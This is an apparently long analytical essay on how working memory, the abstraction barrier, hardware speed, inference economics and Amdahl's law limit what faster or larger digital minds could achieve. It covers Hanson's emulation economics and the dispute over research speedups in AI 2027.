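People with larger working memories tend to reason better. In 2005, Phillip Ackerman and colleagues combined many studies and estimated a correlation of about 0.48 between working memory and general intelligence. Michael Kane and colleagues reanalysed some of the data and found a correlation of 0.72 between working memory and reasoning. On those figures, variation in one accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of the variation in the other.

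This doesn't show that a larger working memory causes better reasoning. Both may depend on something else, such as the ability to control attention. Most adults hold between three and five chunks in working memory, so nobody has data on what happens at ten or a hundred.

The benefit could be larger or smaller than the correlation suggests. A mind that could relate ten things at once could see five-way interactions directly, which would be a new ability rather than a slight improvement. But ten items form 45 pairs and 1,024 possible subsets, while a hundred form 4,950 pairs and about 10^30 subsets, so even a mind that could hold a hundred items would need good judgment about which relations to consider.

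### A long context window is not a large working memory

A language model's context window can hold far more than the four items that limit human working memory, but having a thousand facts in the window doesn't mean that the model can work out a relation that depends on ten of them. Stored text is more like a notebook than working memory in the psychologists' sense, although Genewein and colleagues describe retrieval systems, which fetch stored text when a model needs it, as giving models virtually infinite working memory.

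*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) tested this using Halford's measure. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 had to choose the missing number in a grid from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. When the missing number depended on only one or two others, accuracy was nearly perfect on most grids and 91% on the largest, which had 900 entries. But when it depended on a whole row of nine numbers in a much smaller grid of 81, only GPT-5.2 beat guessing, with 21%.

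Results on the biology questions were similar. The models were given a family tree and a set of genetic sequences, and had to find organisms that had evolved the same feature independently. Average accuracy fell from 35% when there were four such organisms to 1% when there were 25. The number of organisms the models had to relate explained more of the variation in accuracy than the length of the prompt or the sequences did.

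Letting the models think longer made little difference. Raising the output limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384 added two or three percentage points on some of the number grids and almost nothing in chemistry. But 16,384 tokens is not much for a reasoning model, and the paper acknowledges that some answers were invalid because the models ran out of tokens. It gives no human scores for comparison, and people would surely struggle with 25 organisms too. All three models have since had successors.

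Limited communication inside the model is one possible explanation. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model can accurately pass only so much information between the parts of its input. Some problems require more, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, which can depend on links anywhere in the text. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini failed even on fairly small problems of this kind. The paper also proves that writing out intermediate steps can turn any such problem into a series of easy ones.

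The extra tokens helped little in the other tests, but that doesn't contradict the proof, since a suitable series of steps may be very long, or the model may not find it.

Language models have something that resembles working memory more closely than the context window does. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that a model can represent two entities at a single position in the text, the current one and an earlier one, and can use the earlier one to judge order or detect a conflict. A longer context window would not necessarily improve this ability.

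### The abstraction barrier

A mind could have a large working memory and still lack the right concepts. Genewein and colleagues discuss the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis they credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. It holds that AI systems trained mainly on human writing may be able to combine existing human concepts in new ways but not form new ones from raw observations. A single system might then plateau near human level and seem superhuman only because of its speed and memory. Deutsch makes a similar claim about every possible mind, but Lerchner's hypothesis covers only AI trained in this way.

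Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as usual, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

I find this example less persuasive than it first appears, because no human did that either. Newton published his theory of gravitation in 1687 and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. In the 228 years between, other people ran many experiments and developed new concepts. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step, from Kepler's laws of planetary motion to Newton's gravitation.

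Nobody can run the experiment as described, because there isn't enough text from before Newton. De Bernardis (2026) ran a smaller one in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*. He trained a model on general English text with astronomy filtered out, then on astronomy from before Copernicus, and had it complete sentences about the heavens. About 3% of its completions clearly stated that the Earth moves, but it never produced a coherent Sun-centred theory. Before the training on old astronomy, the rate was slightly higher, at about 4%, so I suspect that some modern ideas got through the filter or that the phrase was an accident of ordinary English.

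The model had only 110 million parameters, and most of its output was barely coherent, so its failure is weak evidence for the barrier. Larger historical models exist but are still small. *Introducing talkie* describes one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and its developers know of none larger.

The philosophical argument behind the barrier is also open to question. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a paper on whether AI can be conscious, Lerchner argues that symbols do not exist in physics by themselves, and that an experiencing agent has to divide the continuous world into meaningful states. Even if he is right, a machine might still find useful new patterns without experiencing anything. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. However, people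 supplied the rules and the board, which already divide the game into definite states.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a historical case for something like the barrier. Max Planck explained the radiation from hot objects by proposing that energy comes in discrete amounts, an idea absent from classical physics. On this account, neither more data nor better deduction within the old theory would have been enough. That may be true, but Planck, like a trained model, had learned his physics from other people. His example shows that some discoveries need new concepts, but not that a trained model can't produce them.

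Recent results in mathematics challenge the hypothesis more strongly. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that produced faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and a proof about the equations of fluid flow. But a new proof need not contain a new concept. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. It gives AI examples of the first two but puts a question mark by the third. In one of its human examples, mathematicians found many formulas for π and e over the centuries. Many turned out to be special cases of the theory of continued fractions, and a newer framework called conservative matrix fields now unifies them, doing roughly what the colours did for the dominoes.

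Rediscovering a known law would not settle the matter because, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, the answer may have been in the training data. The paper recommends using unsolved problems and recording the question and the human contribution in advance. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) instead avoids the difficulty by inventing worlds with unfamiliar laws. An AI agent places test particles in a world, watches how they move and tries to work out the law.

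Genewein and colleagues suggest that training through interaction with the world might remove the barrier, and that large groups of AIs might get around it. The second suggestion is weaker when a problem needs a new concept, because a million copies of an AI that all lack the concept may only search among existing ones faster. Learning from the world is limited by the pace of experiments, because a system that forms new physical concepts has to check them against reality.

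## How fast could a digital mind run, and at what price?

A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary computer processor's clock ticks about two billion times a second. This ten-million-fold difference does not by itself show that a digital mind could think ten million times faster than a person. Keith Henson makes a similar comparison in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. He gives the human brain an equivalent clock rate of about 200 ticks a second, notes that 200 million is not fast for a computer, and infers that an uploaded human could run a million times faster.

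### Clock speed and thinking speed

A processor can't do anything that resembles thinking in one tick of its clock. Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor Clock Speeds Are Not How Fast AIs Think*, adds up the delays in the A100, an Nvidia AI chip. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but getting a number from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest, 200 to 350. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large grids of numbers. The A100 takes about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) for even a tiny multiplication of this kind, and about 100 microseconds for one big enough to keep the whole chip busy.

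A model's layers must run one after another, and Erdil assumes 100 layers with two multiplications each. At 100 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, so the model produces 50 tokens a second. The chip's clock ticks 28 million times per token. The chip can work on many people's tokens during those 20 milliseconds, but that doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner.

Erdil also claims that there is "no meaningful sense" in which current models think faster than people. He estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, about as many as an H100, the A100's successor. That would be enough to run a large language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. This part of the argument is weaker because it compares total amounts of computation, while a speed superintelligence is defined by how soon it finishes. A person also can't use those 10^15 operations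 to run a language model, since producing one token by hand would take 63,000 years, as noted earlier.

The figure of 50 tokens a second is not a physical limit. In the comments, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in a network its own multiplying circuit. For a model with 175 billion connections, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, and the engineer thought it could run around a million times faster than a brain. Erdil replied that if such a machine were much larger, a kilometre or more across, light would take too long to cross it for the parts to stay synchronized at a high clock rate. The engineer suggested using thousands of separate chips joined by optical links, though signals would still take time to travel between them. The engineer doubted that anyone would build such a machine, because slower ones that share their circuits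 among many jobs are better value.

### The cost of speeding up an emulation

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson argues that the cost of running a whole brain emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he had put that figure at ten million.

His reason is that a brain has billions of slow parts that all work at once. Suppose 1,000 processors simulate a brain at human speed, each handling 86 million neurons. With 2,000 processors, each has half as many neurons to update and finishes in half the time. The emulation runs twice as fast on twice the hardware, so an hour of its thinking costs the same.

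This can't go on forever, because at some point there is nothing left to divide. *Scales*, a chapter of the book, calls the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional the "top cheap" speed, and estimates it in two ways:

- Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light. That is between one million and 300 million times faster.
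- A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest known circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a parallel program could work out whether a neuron fires in 10,000 such switches, it would run about a million times faster than the neuron.

The second estimate relies on record-breaking circuits. On an ordinary two-gigahertz processor, 10,000 clock ticks take five microseconds, which gives a speedup of 4,000. Hanson acknowledges that energy and cooling costs could lower the top speed at which a mind is cheap to run.

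Communication between processors could also lower a digital mind's maximum speed. Suppose each processor simulates a small cube of brain tissue. If engineers halve the cube's sides to speed up the simulation, each processor has an eighth as many neurons but still has a quarter of the surface through which signals enter and leave. The communication per neuron therefore doubles, and the processors spend more of their time waiting for signals from one another.

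Above the top cheap speed, running a digital mind 1% faster raises the cost by more than 1%. In his blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson guesses that the extra cost becomes infinite at perhaps a billion times human speed.

### How close brain emulation is

Knowing that cost rises in proportion to speed doesn't give us the cost at human speed. The 2008 *Whole Brain Emulation* roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom lists three requirements for an emulation: a scan of the brain fine enough to trace every connection, a way to turn the images into a working model, and enough computing power to run it. The computing power depends on how much detail the model needs. They estimated 10^18 operations a second for a model of which neurons fire and when, 10^22 if it must include the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches, and 10^25 if it must include the cell's chemistry.

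*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil 2025) assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. At the chip's peak rate of 10^15 operations a second, the simplest of the three models would need 1,000 chips to run at human speed, which would cost $2,000 an hour. The second would cost $20 million an hour and the third $20 billion. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) assumed only 10^15 operations a second, which would cost $2 an hour at the same rental price. The highest of these estimates is ten billion times the lowest and nobody knows which is right, so confident forecasts of what emulated labour will cost aren't reliable yet.

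Scanning is still far from covering a whole human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the diagram to build a simple simulation that predicted which neurons take part in feeding when the fly tastes sugar. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 500 million connections. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

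Later in 2025, American and Japanese researchers simulated an entire mouse cortex of about nine million neurons on Fugaku, one of the world's largest supercomputers. They built the model from data on typical cells rather than from a scan of one mouse. Simulating one second of activity took 32 seconds.

### Why Hanson expects a thousand times human speed

Even if an hour of thinking costs the same at every speed up to a million times human speed, most emulations might not run that fast. *Variations*, another chapter of *The Age of Em*, puts the typical speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed, mainly because fast minds have to be close together to talk to one another.

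People take about a tenth of a second to react. In that time a signal at the speed of light can reach somebody 15,000 km away and return, so a video call to almost anywhere on Earth can feel immediate. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would notice delays 1,000 times shorter, so it could talk naturally only with others within 15 km. At a million times human speed, the limit is 15 metres. An emulation at 1,000 times human speed can therefore deal with everyone in a large city, while faster ones must compete for expensive sites near the centre. Hanson expects typical speeds to fall slowly as cities grow.

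An emulation that operates machinery has no use for reactions much faster than the machine's, and emulations that work together want to run at the same speed. Hanson also expects the economy to double every few weeks, so an emulation running much slower than 1,000 times human speed would see its occupation change before its career ended.

The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about offices and cities. A team that rarely needed outsiders could fit into one room and run at a million times human speed. Hanson allows for something like this when he places the fastest emulations on the edges of cities, where they need fewer neighbours.

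### What happens to wages

Hanson's argument about wages depends more on copying than on speed. In *If Uploads Come First*, he imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who agrees to be copied as long as each copy can earn enough for a life worth living after repaying the loan for its hardware. She keeps agreeing to more copies while lawyers' wages are above that level, so wages soon fall to about the lowest that she, or any other upload like her, will accept.

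Hanson told Gizmodo that such a wage would cover the rent on the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Suppose the hardware rents for $1 per hour of thinking, and training one lawyer costs $1 million. If 10,000 copies each work 1,000 hours, training adds ten cents an hour, so the wage is a little over $1.10. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 people have been scanned and their emulations compete for work.

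In this example, running the lawyer 1,000 times faster wouldn't change her wage per hour she experiences. She would earn $1,100 in an ordinary hour, but that hour would feel like 1,000 hours to her, and her hardware would cost 1,000 times as much. For the same reason, Hanson thinks the speed of emulations should add little to economic growth. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), he attributes fast growth to factories that can produce workers as quickly as they produce machines.

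The argument depends on hardware being plentiful. If chips were scarce, their rent would stay high, and much of what the emulations earned would go to the chips' owners. Hanson also says that governments could prevent the fall in wages by restricting copying, but that this would take strong worldwide coordination and surveillance.

Hanson expected emulations to arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. Progress in language models has made that order look unlikely. But his argument about wages would apply to any worker that people could copy, whether or not it was made by scanning a brain.

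### One fast copy or many slow ones

When cost is proportional to speed, one emulation at 21 times human speed costs the same as 21 at human speed. In his 2012 talk, Hanson describes a firm of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates. The top three levels contain 1, 4 and 16 bosses, or 21 in total. A single emulation running at 21 times human speed could do all their jobs, which would remove the need for meetings among them.

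Using one fast mind for several jobs also has drawbacks. *Fast Em Bosses* points out that a mind doing two jobs has skills less well matched to each, and loses time switching between them. Hanson also thinks emulated minds would age, becoming too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries. At 1,000 times human speed, 300 years of thinking would pass in about 110 days, and at a million times, in under three hours. A firm could also save money by copying a rested worker each morning, giving the copy a task and ending it when the task is done, since it would not pay for the copy's sleep or leisure. Hanson estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three, though the original learns nothing from the work.

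AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that doubling an emulation's speed takes twice the computing power but no more memory, whereas running two copies takes twice as much of both. The saving from running one fast copy instead of two is probably tiny, because by Hanson's middle estimate memory becomes a major part of the cost only at about a ten-billionth of human speed.

### The shortest time per token

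Language models already exist, so we can check their speeds and prices. To produce a token, a chip must read the model's weights (parameters) from memory and do arithmetic with them. An H100 chip reads 3.3 trillion bytes a second. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, which occupy 140 billion bytes at two bytes each. If the model fit on a single H100, which it doesn't, reading all the weights would take 42 milliseconds and limit the chip to 24 tokens a second.

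Dividing the weights among N chips makes the reading N times faster. But each chip then has only part of every result, and the chips must combine their parts about four times in each layer. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, the two delays add up as follows:

time per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + bytes of weights ÷ (N × bytes read per second)

The square root appears because engineers arrange the chips in a grid, and each exchange involves roughly one row or column. For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the formula gives these speeds:

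| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The model runs fastest on about 26 chips. Paying for 100 would make it slower, because the chips would spend too long exchanging results. These speeds are somewhat optimistic, since the formula leaves out other delays, such as the time a chip takes to start each operation.

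A model's layers run one after another, so a deep, narrow model is slower than a shallow, wide one with the same number of weights. Larger models usually have more layers, and Erdil finds that top speed falls roughly with the square root of a model's size, so a model four times as large has about half the top speed.

Top speed rises only with the cube root of memory speed, because faster memory does not speed up the exchanges between chips. Groq, which designs chips for running language models, makes one that reads up to 80 trillion bytes a second, 24 times as many as Nvidia's H100. The cube root of 24 is about 2.9, and Erdil reports that Groq's service was two to three times faster than the best service on Nvidia's chips.

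Speculative decoding partly avoids the need for a model to produce tokens one at a time. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses at once, keeping those before the first one it rejects. This works because much of what a model writes is easy to predict. If the small model guesses four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, Erdil's formula gives an average of about three tokens per pass through the large model. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, says the method can double a large model's speed at no extra cost.

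### Why sharing is cheap and slow

An H100 could use a weight for about 300 tokens in the time it takes to read that weight from memory. If it serves only one person, more than 99% of its capacity for arithmetic is idle. Companies therefore process many people's requests in a batch, reading each weight once and using it for all of them.

Sharing chips among many users can greatly reduce the cost per token. At $2 an hour each, 26 chips cost $52 an hour. One person using them alone at 235 tokens a second gets 846,000 tokens an hour, at about $61 per million. If 300 people could share the chips without slowing each other down, the cost would be about 20 cents per million.

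In practice, people sharing a batch do slow each other down. The chips must exchange results for every person in the batch, so the exchanges take longer as the batch grows. The model also stores a record of each conversation and must reread it for every new token. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, the record of a 100,000-token conversation takes up 36 billion bytes, while the weights take up about 244 billion. Once more than about seven such conversations share the chips, the model spends longer reading the records than the weights, and adding people no longer saves much.

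Serving a model is cheapest with large batches on few chips and fastest with small batches on many. Epoch AI calculates that if messages between chips arrived instantly, a company could quadruple a model's speed every time it doubled the cost per token, without limit. Real delays prevent this, and near the top speed even a small gain raises the cost per token sharply.

### What fast serving costs now

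In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, advertised as up to 2.5 times the usual output speed at six times the price ($150 per million output tokens instead of $25). The price includes any profit Anthropic makes, so it is only a rough guide to the cost. To explain prices in 2024, Erdil similarly had to assume that customers behaved as if a token's value rose with about the third power of its speed, so a token that arrived twice as fast was worth eight times as much.

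Specialised chips run models considerably faster. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, a 2025 essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, cites a 70-billion-weight Llama model producing 1,500 tokens a second on hardware from Cerebras. That is 30 times Erdil's figure of 50, and more than six times the best speed in the table. Cerebras builds each chip from a whole wafer of silicon, so signals travel shorter distances and the model needs fewer separate chips. According to mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference*, such chips are often five to ten times faster than an H100, but companies charge more for them than for ordinary fast service.

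Developers can also trade quality for speed. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a programming model that produces more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. It is smaller than GPT-5.3-Codex, which makes it faster but less capable.

Gwern's essay lists ten ways to make a model even faster, including shorter chains of reasoning and chips with the model's weights built permanently into the circuits. Gwern guesses that all of them together might cut the time for a programming task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10. Nobody has tried the combination, and some of the methods might make the model worse.

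Tokens per second, like clock speed, can be a misleading measure of how fast a model solves problems. A model that writes 100 tokens a second and needs 1,000 to solve a problem finishes in 10 seconds, while one that writes 500 a second but needs 20,000 takes 40 seconds.

### A thousand copies or a few fast ones

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and costs $10 per million tokens. One copy writes 180,000 tokens an hour for $1.80, so $1,800 an hour pays for 1,000 copies, which together write 180 million tokens an hour.

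A copy at ten times the speed writes 1.8 million tokens an hour. How many the same budget buys depends on how much more each token costs at that speed:

| Price per token, compared with base speed | Fast copies | Tokens per hour | Time for 180 million tokens of separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100 | 180 million | 1 hour |
| 2 times | 50 | 90 million | 2 hours |
| 6 times | 16 | 29 million | about 6 hours |
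| 100 times | 1 | 1.8 million | 100 hours |

A fast copy finishes a single 180,000-token chain of reasoning in six minutes and a slow one takes an hour, whichever row applies. The price determines how much other work the buyer gives up to save those 54 minutes.

Hanson's emulations would be in the first row up to their top cheap speed, so their owners could run them faster and still get the same amount of work for the same budget. Language models are further down the table. Anthropic's fast mode cost six times as much per token for only 2.5 times the speed. At those rates, the budget would buy 66 copies, which would finish the chain in 24 minutes but write only a sixth as many tokens as the 1,000 slow ones in the same time.

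Six is close to the square of 2.5. If the price kept rising with the square of the speed, ten times the speed would cost 100 times as much per token, and the whole budget would buy one copy. This estimate is a guess from a single price, and specialised chips can probably do better. A buyer can also save money by paying for speed only on the part of a job that holds up the rest.

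## When does faster thinking help, and where does it stop helping?

Ignoring cost, one mind running at 1,000 times human speed would usually be more useful than 1,000 minds at normal speed. The fast mind could do all their jobs in turn, spending 3.6 seconds of every hour on each, which would feel to it like an hour's work. But 1,000 ordinary minds couldn't always match the fast mind's pace, because adding people hardly speeds up a chain of dependent steps such as the 100-step proof.

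The fast mind would still lack some of what a crowd has. Genewein and colleagues think the intelligence of human organisations comes mainly from working in parallel and from the diversity that specialisation brings. Speed makes up for the lack of parallel work. It also partly makes up for the lack of diversity, since ten years of training would take less than four days, but the mind would still have only one temperament.

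A crowd can also be in many places at once. If a rare flower blooms for one week a year, 1,000 botanists can examine it in 1,000 valleys. A fast mind with one body can examine it in only one valley, unless somebody puts cameras in the others.

### Problems that resist division

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many important problems require a long chain of steps that can't be divided among processors. Some chains may only look indivisible because nobody has found the right way to divide them. In the paper's Sudoku example, a solver can fill many blanks independently in an easy puzzle, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard one, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. The example is imperfect, because processors could each try a different guess in the hard puzzle,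 but the number of guesses can grow exponentially with the length of the chain they replace.

Liu and colleagues formally define a problem as "inherently serial" if no parallel method can solve it with many processors in few rounds. The number of processors may grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, but the number of rounds may grow only as a power of the logarithm of that size. Adding a million numbers is not inherently serial. Half a million processors can each add a pair, then a quarter of a million can add those results in pairs, and so on, which gives the total after 20 rounds instead of 999,999 steps.

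One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight simple rules determine each cell in the next row from the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so a shortcut to a distant row would also be a shortcut for every other computation. Colliding billiard balls can also imitate any computer, which suggests that nobody can, in general, predict physical systems exactly without working through the steps in between.

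This depends on the assumption that some problems with reasonably quick solutions have no fast parallel ones, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. It also concerns the worst case, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most of the cases people meet, or get close enough to the answer. For example, an engineer can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking any of its molecules.

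Some experiments suggest that sequential computation can help more than parallel computation. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which networks learned to move a simulated humanoid, and one with eight narrow layers did better than one with four layers that were 16 times as wide. They also cite work on mathematics problems in which one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among shorter chains that used the same number of tokens in total. However, parallel attempts might do better with a reliable way of checking answers than with voting.

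### Amdahl's law

Even a fast mind cannot hurry the parts of a job that happen outside it. Let a project take one unit of time, of which a fraction p is thinking and the rest, 1 − p, is waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes s times faster, it takes p/s instead of p, while the waiting takes as long as before. So

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors could speed up a program only up to a limit.

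For a research project of 100 weeks, with 80 weeks of thinking and 20 of waiting, the law gives these results:

| Thinking speed | Weeks of thinking | Weeks of waiting | Total weeks | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 times | 40 | 20 | 60 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 8 | 20 | 28 | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 times | 0.08 | 20 | 20.1 | 5.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

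The first tenfold increase saves 72 weeks, and no further increase can save more than another eight.

A large team does worse on the same project if much of the thinking is serial. Suppose 50 of the 80 weeks of thinking are a chain of dependent steps, and the other 30 can be divided among people. A team of 1,000 still needs those 50 weeks plus the 20 weeks of waiting, so it takes about 70 weeks, only about 1.4 times as fast as one person.

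A small amount of waiting can greatly reduce the benefit of very fast thinking. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a digital mind on existing hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a person. If 1% of a project's time were spent on waiting that faster thinking couldn't shorten, such a mind would finish the project only about 99 times faster.

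### Arranging to wait less

Amdahl's law assumes that the fast thinker does the project the same way as the slow one, but the fast thinker could use some of the 20 weeks of waiting to look for a better plan. At 1,000 times human speed, those weeks would feel like more than 380 years. If the waiting consists of ten two-week experiments, choosing them well enough to need only five would raise the maximum speedup from five to ten. Replacing nine of them with simulations would raise it to 50. Running all ten at once would do the same if none depended on another's result.

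Even when each experiment depends on the last, the thinker can run them all at once, but this takes many more experiments. Suppose each experiment has two possible results. The thinker can work out in advance what it would try after every possible series of results, start all those experiments on the same day, and afterwards read only the ones that turned out to matter. A chain of ten would take 1,023 experiments, and a chain of 20 would take more than a million.

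Simulation works only when people already know enough about a system to model it. A chemist can often simulate a small molecule from known physics, but simulating a clinical trial would require facts about the human body that nobody has measured yet.

### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and accelerate it. They estimated that research would go 5 times faster with a superhuman programmer, 25 times with a superhuman AI researcher, 250 times with a superintelligent AI researcher, and 2,000 times with a full superintelligence. They thought people would need well over a century to do the same work without help from AI or extra computing power, but in the scenario these speedups shorten it to a few years.

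Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such speedups require almost every detail of research to go faster. The forecasters had already answered a version of this objection. Progress can triple even though nothing takes less time, if AI chooses experiments that each yield three times as much information. This holds even when running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, a case where Amdahl's law seems to limit the gain to a factor of two.

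Newman replied that research involves many other activities, such as cleaning data and designing tests, and that better choices in one don't make up for delays in all the rest. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he imagined 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the workload. If AI doesn't help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work gets no faster, so research as a whole can speed up by at most 100 times.

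The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that those ten activities wouldn't exist, because *AI 2027* defines its superhuman researcher as better than people at whatever the research requires. He used pure mathematics as a comparison, assuming it needs no computing power. If a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians ran at 1,000 times human speed, he would expect mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster.

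In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman accepted the point about definitions and withdrew his objection in its original form. He added that an AI with no weak spots might take longer to build, and he remained unsure whether AI researchers could work around fixed supplies of computing power and data.

Greenblatt guessed that better judgment and perfect execution might make experiments with the same computing power more than 100 times as useful. He reasoned that the typical employee of an AI company is probably ten times worse at using computing power than the best one, and that an AI could be ahead of the best by twice that gap. Both figures are guesses, and they concern how well the AI thinks rather than how fast, so they do little to show that speed alone would be enough.

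One commenter on the follow-up imagined an AI company with 300 mediocre researchers who think 100 times more slowly than normal. The commenter argued that this company would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI with the same computers, and that anyone who accepts this should also expect a large speedup in the opposite case. The commenter allowed that the two cases might not be quite symmetrical, and Amdahl's law suggests that they can be very asymmetrical. In the 100-week project, thinking 100 times more slowly makes the work take 80 times as long (8,020 weeks), while thinking 100 times faster speeds it up less than fivefold.

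### What doesn't speed up with thought

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks what would hold back a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of AI copies that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists five limits:

- The outside world has its own pace. Cells can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of people often take years.
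- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely adds only about ten days to the forecast. Thinking faster about the same measurements adds none.
- People impose constraints, including laws, the rules for clinical trials and their own reluctance to change their habits.
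- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Genewein and colleagues argue that in AI research, even digital researchers running at superhuman speed would have to wait for the results of larger and larger experiments. This limit is strictest for physical experiments, but it also affects those run entirely on computers. Better hardware would shorten these, but factories can't make new chips as fast as digital researchers can think.

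Amodei expects these limits to be most severe at first. Given time, an intelligent system could build a bigger accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals. He thinks enough talented researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology, such as new measuring tools, at least ten times faster. One of his examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool adapted from a bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about that system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

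The example suggests that some discoveries are delayed by the lack of an idea rather than the lack of an experiment. It is weaker evidence that faster thinking would produce the idea. Amodei notes that a small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and he takes that as a sign of skill.

Others think Amodei gives the limits too much weight. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong page about the essay, objects that nobody can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. That seems right, but there may still be no way around them, or finding one may take a long time.

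### Replacing experiments with thought

Economists have tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments in AI research, where experiments mostly take computing time. They use the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how much a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If the company responds by using 2% more computing per researcher, σ is 2. If it uses 0.5% more, σ is 0.5.

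When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a shortage of computing. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of computing puts a ceiling on progress however much thinking there is. If computing stays at today's level and the amount of thinking grows s times, the usual formula is

speed of progress = (1 − p + p × s^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

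Here p is the weight given to thinking. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula turns into Amdahl's law.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives thinking and computing equal weight and calculates how fast AI software could improve with unlimited thinking and no extra computing. Small changes in σ make an enormous difference:

| σ | ρ | Greatest possible speedup |
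|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | no limit |

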